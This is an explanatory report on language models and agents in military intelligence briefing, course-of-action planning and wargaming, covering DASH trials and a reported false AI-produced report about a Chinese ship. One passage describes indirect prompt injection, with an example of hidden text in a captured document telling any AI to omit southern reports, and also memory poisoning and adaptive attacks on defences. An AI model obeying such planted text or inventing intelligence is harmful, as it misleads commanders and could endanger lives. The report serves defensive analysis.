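An agent on a secret network cannot search a top secret archive, and a database behind a jammed link may return no results. Unless the program records the failure separately, a search that did not run looks the same in the briefing as one that found nothing. An officer who reads that there are no reports of bridging equipment needs to know whether the search ran.

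Missing reports are also hard to search for. If a patrol misses its 2:00 call, that may be the most important fact of the night, but there is no message for the agent to retrieve. A human watchkeeper with a list of call times would notice, but an agent will notice only if someone has given it the list and told it to check the reports against it.

### Systems in use and systems announced

American intelligence agencies began using language models to summarize material before the armed forces began talking about agents. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-developed tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified and commercially available material and answers follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, advised treating such models like a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone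 to making things up.

The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit took similar software to sea in 2024. Captain Kristin Enzenauer used language models supplied by Vannevar Labs, a defence technology company, to translate and summarise foreign news. Captain Will Lowdon used them to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports for the unit's commanders. Both described the work to MIT Technology Review in April 2025, and Lowdon said they still had to validate the sources.

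In the Maven Smart System, language models help with targeting and with questions about the data. Anthropic's Claude was one of the models. The journalist Katrina Manson said in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Those figures don't measure accuracy. A hundred officers working ten-hour shifts could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets, but only twelve minutes on each of 5,000.

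More models are coming to classified networks. In May 2026, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their AI on networks for secret and more tightly restricted data: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Anthropic, which was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon, was not on the list.

Agent Network is meant to work without waiting for questions. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the programme in partnership with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The programme builds on Palantir's work for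 Maven. A newer company, Lumbra, provides the orchestration software, which assigns work to agents and passes results between them.

The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, which makes it a decision-support system. Under this description, agents can still choose which developments and options to present to a commander, and the programme is designed for them to do so.

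Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, called the programme "warfighting AI at operational scale". But the launch announcement gives no number of users, no error rate and no example of an operation in which a commander used it. It says Agent Network "will be subject to" testing and evaluation throughout development and fielding.

| System | What people have used | What remains a plan or lacks a published measure |
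|---|---|---|
| Osiris | Summaries and follow-up questions on open sources | Accuracy of the summaries |
| Marine unit's tool | Translation, summaries, daily and weekly reports | Accuracy; officers gave only their impressions |
| Language models in Maven | Questions in ordinary language; faster processing of targets | Whether the additional targets were correct |
| Models from the eight companies | Agreements to integrate them into classified networks | How widely staffs will use them, and for what |
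| Agent Network | Launched with three commands | Options within seconds; results of testing |

Continuous scanning, unlike answering a single question, can produce mostly false alerts even when the error rate is low, because few of the documents checked are relevant. For example, agents might check 10,000 cargo lists in a month, two of which include weapons parts. If the agents flag both and wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest, officers receive 52 alerts, 50 of them false. An officer who acted on an alert without further checks would be wrong 96% of the time.

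### How a briefing goes wrong

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. Where the records have a gap, it may be more likely to invent something plausible than to state that nothing is known. The made-up names for map lines at Fort Polk were errors of this kind. Retrieval reduces these errors by giving the model real records, but it does not eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering made false or unsupported statements in between 17% and 33% of answers. The tests used 2024 models and questions about American law. Still, an intelligence section often has no equivalent of the public databases where lawyers can look up a case.

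Professional review does not always catch made-up claims. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports that the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI in business after researchers found errors and false claims in its case studies. It also reports that the Pentagon uses AI to write reports that Congress requires, and that its process for checking them is unclear.

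Lost caveats are harder to spot, because every remaining word may have a basis in the records. An analyst at the river writes, "Possible bridging equipment, seen once through cloud, low confidence." Each later version is shorter and reads better. The first summary has "possible bridging equipment in the south", the second has "bridging equipment in the south", and the briefing states that the enemy is preparing to cross there.

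Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured a similar drift in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and found that three widely used models stated the findings too broadly in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy did not solve the problem. The odds of an overly broad statement were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. In war, a lost detail can be decisive. The headline of a report in The Decoder on American targeting with AI mentioned a missed note that one target was a school.

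Summaries can also cite one another. If three agents each summarise the intercept and the program files their summaries with the other reports, a later search finds four documents about a build-up in the south, all based on one radio message. Data fusion has to guard against the same double counting, but it is harder to detect in prose because the four texts use different words. The summaries may even rank above the original because they use the same staff vocabulary as the officer's question, while the intercept is a broken conversation in another language.

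A model receives the officer's instructions and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates an order from a quotation. An enemy can exploit this by planting instructions in a document. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that text planted in a web page could redirect an assistant that read the page, an attack it called indirect prompt injection. On the river, a document on a captured phone might contain a line in tiny white type, unnoticeable to a person who opened it, telling any AI system to leave out reports from the southern road. The more channels an army opens to the public, as Ukraine has with its chatbot for sightings of Russian troops, the more people can send such text.

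The agent's memory can make any of these faults last longer. For example, the agent might note at 3 a.m. that the southern intercept was probably a deception. If an analyst corrects the underlying report at 4 a.m. but nobody corrects the note, the officers who come on watch at 6 a.m. will get answers based on it. They will have little reason to question the note because they never saw the original exchange. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could plant false entries in ChatGPT's memory through a document or web page, and that the entries persisted into later conversations.

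### Twenty steps at 98%

An agent that answers the question about the south might take 20 steps, counting each search, tool call and summary. If every step is 98% reliable, and the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about one briefing in three contains at least one error. If a checker catches and corrects four errors in five, the chance of an uncaught error at each step falls from 2% to 0.4%:

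(1 − 0.02 × 0.2)²⁰ = 0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.92

The checker greatly improves reliability, but errors still accumulate over longer jobs. In a 100-step job, the chance of a flawless run is 13% without the checker and 67% with it. Some errors will not affect the commander's decisions, such as a misspelt village name in a report that nobody uses.

Real questions vary in risk. Suppose half involve clear reports, where each step is 99.5% reliable, and half involve jammed or contradictory reports, where each step is 96.5% reliable. The average is still 98%, but the agent now completes 90% of the easy questions without an error and only 49% of the hard ones, which are the questions on which a commander most needs help.

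An early error also causes later ones. If the agent attributes the intercept to the wrong enemy unit at step three, it will then look up that unit's vehicles, fuel state and route. The briefing looks sound because these mistakes are consistent with one another.

The checker's figure is the most fragile because catching four in five errors is realistic only if the checker has different weaknesses from the agent. If both use the same model or the same outdated record, the checker might catch only one error in five, which would lower the success rate from 92% to 72%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than an officer might assume.

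### The Chinese ship

The best-known failure of this kind became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published the exclusive *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's account of what followed relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

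An analyst at Special Operations Command had questioned a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that this information came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

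The military began preparing an interception. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages from CNN in which two of the sources describe armed personnel getting ready to board, and two say that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

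Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. Ynet reports that it was unclear whether the analyst used a commercial product or one built for the government, and a former senior official said the two are not necessarily very different. The chatbot used classified signals intelligence, which suggests it had access to a classified network, but either type of product could have that access. No published evidence connects it to Maven, and Agent Network did not launch until June.

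Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to "potential AI-hallucination" in intelligence that the Pacific command had distributed. The senators also asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. IANS notes that the material they released did not independently establish what had happened.

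CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. It may have invented the material, or it may have picked the most alarming use for a real item in the manifest. Carbon fibre and vacuum pumps, for example, are used in ordinary factories as well as in uranium centrifuges. An officer could catch an invented item by checking the manifest, but assessing an ambiguous one would take someone who knows the trade in such goods.

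Human analysts made a very similar mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks while the governments argued, and when inspectors opened its containers in Saudi Arabia, they found no such chemicals. In 2026, though, one analyst could use a chatbot to combine the sources, reach the conclusion and produce a finished-looking report, and fewer people had to read the evidence.

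### Safeguards and their measured effects

Source links are the most common safeguard. Each sentence in the briefing links to the record behind it, so that an officer can check the intercept itself. The link has to lead to the original record, because another agent's summary may also be wrong, and the record has to support the sentence. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) checked four AI search engines by hand and found that about 75% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and that only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. Newer systems may do better, but an officer who sees a link and does not open it becomes more confident in the sentence without having checked it.

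Software can check part of a briefing against its sources. It can confirm that a quoted phrase occurs in the cited record, that the record is no older than the briefing implies, and that several citations do not all lead back to one intercept. These simple comparisons do not require a language model. Deciding whether the conclusion follows from the evidence still takes judgement.

Confidence labels tell the reader how far to trust a statement. American intelligence standards require analysts to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence. A language model can copy this wording without a sound basis for it. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI compared the model's confidence in its answers to exam-style questions with how often those answers were right. On average, the two differed by less than one percentage point before the training that turned the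 model into an assistant, and by about seven points afterwards. Staffs can test an agent's labels in exercises, where the umpires know the truth. If only 70% of the statements it marks as 90% certain are correct, officers can treat that label as meaning about 70%.

An independent check works best when the checker uses different evidence. For the southern build-up, a second drone flight is more useful than a second model that reads the same intercept. When only the records are available, the checker should see the claim and the original records but not the first agent's reasoning, which could lead it to the same mistake. Human reviewers need similar protection. Research described by Defense One (2026) found that people rely on an AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

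Hidden instructions have proved difficult to filter out. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated office tasks with attacks planted in the emails and documents that agents read. The attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate detector cut that to 8%. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*) tailored their attacks to twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. A hostile intelligence service would also tailor its attacks, so the second result is the better guide for a military staff.

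Restricting what an agent can do is more dependable than trying to recognise every attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot call tools, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. The system completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. This design can stop a captured document from making an agent send files or change its plan, but it cannot prevent the document from containing false claims or distorting the second model's summary.

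If each note in the program's memory lists its sources and an expiry time, the program can withdraw the 3 a.m. note about a deception as soon as an analyst corrects the report it was based on. Officers taking over a watch can also request a fresh search of the original reports on the few most important points and compare the results with the notes.

In the case of the Chinese ship, a plain label might have helped before any of these. Officials learned that AI had helped to produce the report only when they examined it shortly before the boarding. With a mark that stays with AI-written text through every change of format, the first reader would have known, and a rule could have required someone to compare the report with the manifest before aircraft took off. Schuler, citing CNN, reports that American military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures and have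 no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so officers in one command cannot assume that a report from another has passed the checks they would have made themselves.

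## Generating courses of action

Even with an accurate briefing, the staff at the river have to work out what the brigade could do about the enemy column. Software can now draft courses of action in seconds, but their quality depends largely on what people gave the program beforehand.

### From an order to a list of options

A planning program needs five kinds of input. At the river they might be:

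- objective: hold both bridges until Thursday;
- forces: two battalions on the bank and one in reserve, with their strength, fuel and weapons;
- terrain: the roads, the woods, and a north bridge that carries forty tonnes;
- time: four hours until the enemy could attack;
- rules: no artillery fire within 500 metres of the village clinic.

Developers turn these into constraints, conditions that every plan must meet. A plan that sends a sixty-tonne tank over the north bridge breaks one, so the program discards it.

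The objective is the hardest of the five to state, because orders leave a lot unstated. An order to take a hill usually implies securing the road that leads to it. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) argue in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that mission analysis, the step that identifies the objective, requires more precision than any other part of automated planning because every later step builds on it.

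Language models do mission analysis only moderately well. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models the documents for ten invented crises, asked for a mission analysis of each, and graded the results against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62% of them. Across sixteen models in the main test, the briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer. In one scenario, American forces protect Cuban civilians while a separate order calls for plans to change the regime. A good brief points out that the two missions must be kept separate, or the protection will look like a pretext for invasion.

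Six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard to spot because they leave no wrong sentence in the brief. The models were good at carrying forward constraints (72%) but poor at identifying the decisions the commander would later face (38%). Each model averaged three to five specific mistakes per brief, such as treating a tentative finding as fact. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs from human staffs for comparison, so the scores do not show whether officers would have done better.

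### How the weights decide the ranking

Many plans usually meet all the constraints, and the program needs a way to rank them. A simple scoring function is:

score = w₁ × success − w₂ × losses − w₃ × time − w₄ × risk

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the four weights add up to 1. Two plans for the reserve might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Send the whole reserve north | Send one company north |
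|---|---|---|
| Success: chance of holding the north bridge | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Losses: expected share of the units sent | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Time: share of the four hours needed to get into position | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Risk: chance that the enemy crosses in the south | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Score with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | **0.53** | 0.44 |
| Score with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.14 | **0.20** |

The enemy, the road and the troops are the same in the last two rows. If the weights on losses and time stay at 0.1, the ranking reverses once the weight on risk exceeds 0.28.

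The choice of units has the same effect as a weight. If a programmer divides times by eight hours instead of four, both time values halve, and a slow plan loses half as many points for being slow.

The weights express how much danger the brigade should accept in the south to make the bridge in the north safer. That decision belongs to the commander, who answers for the result, but the contractor makes it if its default settings stay in place.

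Few commanders would want to enter weights as decimals, but the staff can ask about tradeoffs instead. Suppose the commander would accept at most ten more points of risk in the south to gain twenty points of success in the north. Each point of risk should then weigh twice as much as a point of success. The staff can also run several sets of weights and report where the ranking changes. A plan that ranks first under every set needs less discussion than one that ranks first only when the weight on risk is below 0.28.

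### Searching for the best plan

The oldest approach is to generate many plans and keep the one with the highest score. Its inputs are a list of units, the actions each can take, a model that predicts the results, and a scoring function.

If six companies can each take one of four tasks at one of three start times, each company has 12 choices. Together they have 12⁶, or about three million, possible plans. A computer that scores 100,000 plans a second would take half a minute to score them all. With twelve companies, it would take nearly three years.

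Larger problems therefore need shortcuts. Some programs build plans piece by piece and abandon any partial plan that already breaks a constraint or can no longer beat the best one found. Genetic algorithms start with random plans, combine parts of the better ones, make small random changes and repeat. They often find a good plan quickly but can't guarantee the best one. Both methods compare plans using only the scoring function and the model of combat, so errors in either can lead to a worse plan. If the model overstates the speed of tanks on a muddy road, the search will favour plans that depend on that speed.

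Reinforcement learning does the search in advance, during training. A program plays a simulated battle repeatedly and learns which actions tend to raise its score. The trained program then picks each unit's next move, but it is harder for a staff to read and discuss than a written plan. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes one such system, which was trained on 112,000 simulated battles in a single scenario and tested on that same scenario. Goecks and Waytowich argue that such systems adapt poorly to new forces or terrain without more training.

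### Plans from language models

Goecks and Waytowich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, built COA-GPT, an alternative that needed no training battles. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, the mission, a description of the terrain, a list of every unit's position and short excerpts from military doctrine. Within seconds the model returned a named plan with a summary and one command for each friendly unit. Each command was either to move to a point, fighting anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. An officer could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

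Researchers tested COA-GPT's plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which a task force crosses a river by four bridges. Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and the game ran each plan ten times. The text version beat earlier AI systems on average score even without human feedback. The best version, with feedback, came within 3.4% of a human expert who steered the units throughout the battle.

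COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the earlier systems or the expert. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because its units received one order at the start and kept to it. The game added ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted ten for each friendly unit lost, a weighting few commanders would choose for their own soldiers. One-for-one trades therefore left the score unchanged, which may have partly hidden how serious the losses were.

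The human feedback was the same two scripted instructions each time. One was to attack the enemy's aircraft with both aviation units, and the other was to assign the scout unit to a particular bridge and split most of the remaining force in two. Part of the improvement therefore came from the human's plan. The enemy was also scripted, and its ground units defended fixed positions. Goecks and Waytowich did not test a second map, an enemy with a strategy of its own, or a panel of officers judging the plans.

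Later systems split the work among several agents. In *IFPV* (2026), one group of agents turns the commander's intent into actions step by step, and a simulated opponent tests the result. Mission success was 19.4% higher and average cost 41.7% lower than when a language model wrote the plan in a single step. These results do not show how either method would compare with a trained staff.

Park and colleagues, who work for South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the state's defence research agency, propose a system that covers the whole planning process. It takes in orders, images, speech and sensor readings. A language model extracts the tasks, other models map the terrain and the enemy, and a planner generates options. A simulation then estimates each option's chance of success and likely damage, and the system recommends one.

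In this design, a generative model trained on the enemy's doctrine adds guesses about unseen units to the enemy map, such as artillery behind a ridge. The map shows observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. The planner would need to preserve that distinction, or it might route a company around a battery that does not exist.

Park and colleagues say the system must explain its recommendation, including the phase in which each plan gains or loses its advantage, but their paper proposes a design and reports no experiment. They also write that current AI can generate all possible options once it has the routes, enemy positions and friendly capabilities. Since just six companies allow three million combinations, "all" can only mean a handful of broad types.

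### Planning against an enemy who reacts

So far, the score for each plan has assumed that the enemy's plan is fixed. Suppose that sending the whole reserve north gives a 90% chance of holding the river if the attack comes in the north, but only 20% if it comes in the south. Sending one company gives 70% and 60%. If the staff are 80% sure of a northern attack, sending the whole reserve gives a 76% chance overall and sending one company gives 68%, so the whole reserve should go. If they are less than two-thirds sure, sending one company is better.

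An enemy whose drone sees the reserve leave can attack in the south. The first plan's chance of success then falls to 20% and the second's to 60%. Game-theoretic planners therefore compare plans by how well they do against the opponent's best reply. This protects against surprise, but it can make a commander too cautious if the enemy has no drone and cannot change direction in time.

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, tried a version of this on 50 invented scenarios, from air-defence missions to humanitarian evacuations. The program takes in a scenario and a plan for one side, Blue, and returns a reply from the other side, Red, with scores for both. It rates each plan by the formula

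quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

Blue won 92% of the simulated fights when Red made a single reply, but 82% when Red drew eight replies and used the best against the same Blue plans. A plan's record against one enemy response is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do against a more thorough opponent.

The enemy in this test was stronger but not truly adaptive, because the program picked the Red plan that scored highest on Red's own measure of quality, whatever Blue did. It did not reward Red for exploiting a weakness in Blue's plan, the way the enemy at the river does when it turns south.

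Vidra and colleagues also tried a council of five agents that proposed plans, covering manoeuvre, intelligence, cyber, supply and protection. Red agents criticised the plans, and the program revised the top two. Blue still won 82% of the time, and the revisions did not measurably reduce the pressure from Red's strongest reply. The plans came from simple random sampling, and no language model or military expert took part, so the results concern the method of comparison more than the quality of any planner. Vidra and colleagues acknowledge this. They also report discovering that, because of a bug, a setting meant to change how a scenario was framed had no effect.

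### DASH 1 and DASH 2

The US Air Force has tested planning software with working crews in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a team of military programmers spend two weeks writing tools at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle, then use the tools in a simulation. The plans are much smaller than a brigade's, and typically specify which aircraft should attack a target, by what route and with what support.

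DASH 1, in April 2025, covered the early step of deciding which actions against a ship, aircraft or other object are possible, permissible and desirable. Crews worked through a scenario unaided, then similar ones with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article from the Air Force's public affairs staff, reports that decisions took a seventh of the time and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Its error rate was about the same as the humans'. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the aided runs came second.

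In July, for its DASH 2 experiment, the Air Force asked seven teams for tools that match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools produced recommendations in less than ten seconds. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Accuracy was "on par with human performance", and a single change to one vendor's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

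Nobody can read 6,000 solutions in an hour, since at ten seconds each they would take almost 17 hours. At 70% validity, about 1,800 of them would be wrong. Crews therefore depend on the software's ranking to put the good ones first. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, by a reporter who watched part of the trial, describes such ranked lists, often with reasons attached. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

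Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the trials, was more cautious than the press release. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports him saying that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might choose an infrared-guided weapon without taking account of cloud.

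Claude's account and the press release can both be right. If humans and software each get 30% of their plans wrong, a crew that writes three plans will have about one bad plan, while software that generates ten will have three. The crew also knows its plans' weak points because it argued about them for 15 minutes. Someone has to check the software's plans for problems afterwards, and the cloud is easy to miss when the aircraft, range and weapon all look right.

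The speed figures also call for caution. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, or 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. The accounts do not explain the difference, and none of the figures clearly includes the time a person needs to check a plan before acting on it.

### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

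DASH 3, held in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British crews, tested complete courses of action with timing, fuel, routes and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

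Henley doesn't name the judges, define "viable" or give the number of plans. Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation to the Air Force, which ran the trial and hopes to buy such tools. It is also unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

Testing a system on more plans gives a more precise estimate of its accuracy. If the best system got 29 of 30 plans right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. If it got 290 of 300 right, the range would narrow to between 94% and 98%. These ranges assume that the plans are independent, which 300 variations on a few problems would not be.

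The 97% is also the score of the best of several systems, while the 48% describes human performance in general. The Air Force has not published scores for the other systems or for the best crew. A fair comparison would use either the best score or the average score for both groups.

Ohlund described further limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Most crew members had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the weapons data they normally rely on.

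The human crews and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and tables of missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the crews forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best system had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software in advance. A crew with someone to condense the briefing into a one-page table might have done better than 48%.

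In the software's favour, it was new to the problems too, and real wars produce unfamiliar problems under pressure. The result is decent evidence that well-prepared software can outperform crews working outside their training, but much weaker evidence about how it would compare with an experienced joint staff that has its own data.

Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. But the simulation did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example. Organisers introduced weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that developers had fixed the problem with infrared weapons and cloud.

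First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A plan counted as viable can still need work. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

### Trials in 2026

At its Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) in May 2026, the Air Force linked the three functions from the earlier trials. One tool proposed actions against a target, a second matched weapons to those actions, and a third built the full plan. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. A mistake by the first tool could carry through to the final plan.

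In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and could now finish five or six in that time. The crew had also had a week's practice, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement. Henley does not report what share of the plans were viable. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions and more viable options.

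In another DASH trial in July, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may attack, during the simulation. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the crews and companies could see measurements of each run as it happened, and that the experiment focused on game theory, using ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes researchers analysing the operators' workload. Neither account gives results for the quality of the plans. The trials have become more realistic since DASH 3, but less evidence from them has been published.

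### When a plan passes every check

A program can enforce only the constraints someone has written down. In Claude's example, the aircraft could reach the target, the weapon could destroy it and the rules allowed the attack. No constraint covered cloud, so the program accepted the plan.

A plan can also fail because its parts conflict. Suppose two companies at the river each have a correct march time, but both need the same narrow road at 3 a.m. A program that checks each company separately will miss the conflict.

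Optimisation tends to push plans to the edge of what the constraints permit. If a company must have enough fuel to reach the bridge, the highest-scoring plan may have it arrive with empty tanks. Tight schedules have the same weakness, because a single delay can disrupt every later step.

A plan may also comply with every rule and still defeat the purpose of the mission. In the Cuban scenario, landing troops early to prepare for regime change could be feasible, well supplied and quick, but it would destroy the justification for their presence.

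Rule checks address the first three of these problems. After DASH 2, a developer could add a rule that rejects infrared weapons when cloud lies between the aircraft and the target. Another rule could compare road timetables across all units, and a third could require a fuel reserve of 20%. Ordinary code can run these checks on every plan, whichever method produced it, and report which rule a rejected plan broke.

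Some limits should be hard constraints rather than terms in the score used to rank plans. If a plan loses 0.3 points for damaging a clinic and gains 0.4 for destroying the target behind it, the net score will favor recommending the strike. A constraint against damaging clinics removes that plan before ranking, but only if the clinic is marked on the map.

The purpose of a mission is hard to put into code, so officers have to check for themselves whether each plan serves it. If an officer needs five minutes per plan, checking ten plans takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as the crew in DASH 2 needed to write three plans by hand. The officer will probably read only the top two or three, which gives the weights behind the ranking even more influence. Starting from a machine's draft may also narrow the range of plans officers think of.

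Edits can also introduce errors. If the operations officer moves one company to a different road, the march times, fuel and artillery support may all change, so the program should run every check again on the edited plan. It should also record each edit and the reason for it, so that developers can find missing rules, for example when three officers in a month replace an infrared weapon because of cloud. At MASH the programmers sat directly behind the crews and changed the tools as complaints came in, an arrangement that a brigade in the field will rarely have. The laboratory's lead for the trial said that the number and quality of plans rose markedly in the second week.

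## Testing plans in simulated conflicts

Rule checks can show that a company has enough fuel for its march, but they can't show what happens when the enemy shells the road, so staffs also wargame the plan. One officer states what the brigade does, another answers as the enemy, and the first responds. For example, the operations officer sends a company north at the river, the intelligence officer shells the junction it has to pass, and the staff discover that nobody has planned a second route. Each round takes time, so a hurried staff may play each plan only once, against the enemy response it considers most likely.

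### How software plays out a plan

Software tests a plan using a combat simulation and agents that make decisions for the people involved. The simulation calculates physical results, such as how far a column drives in ten minutes, whether a drone sees it through the trees, and how many vehicles a salvo destroys. One agent controls the enemy, others control allies, and others decide whether villagers stay home or fill the road with cars. Each turn, the agents choose actions based on what their side could know, and the simulation calculates the results. Because a shell that misses in one run may hit in the next, the software repeats the battle many times with different random numbers and reports how often the plan succeeded.

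In March 2025 the Pentagon awarded Thunderforge, a project to draft plans and wargame them automatically, to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the US commands for the Pacific and Europe as Thunderforge's first users.

### A thousand runs of a wrong model

Suppose the reserve company has to reach the north bridge before the enemy column. The staff enter an average march time of 45 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, and an average enemy arrival time of 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 15. The company's lead therefore averages 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 15²), or about 18 minutes, and the company arrives first in about 80% of runs. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points after 1,000 runs and a quarter of a point after 100,000.

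That margin covers only chance within the model. If the 45 minutes came from a table for dry roads and it has been raining since Monday, all 100,000 runs contain the same mistake. The staff can expose it by varying the assumptions as well as the random numbers:

| Chance that the company arrives first | Enemy takes 60 minutes on average | Enemy takes 45 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes 45 minutes on average | 80% | 50% |
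| Company takes 60 minutes on average | 50% | 20% |

The estimate now ranges from 20% to 80%. This is less reassuring than 80% plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, but the staff can see from it that someone should inspect the road.

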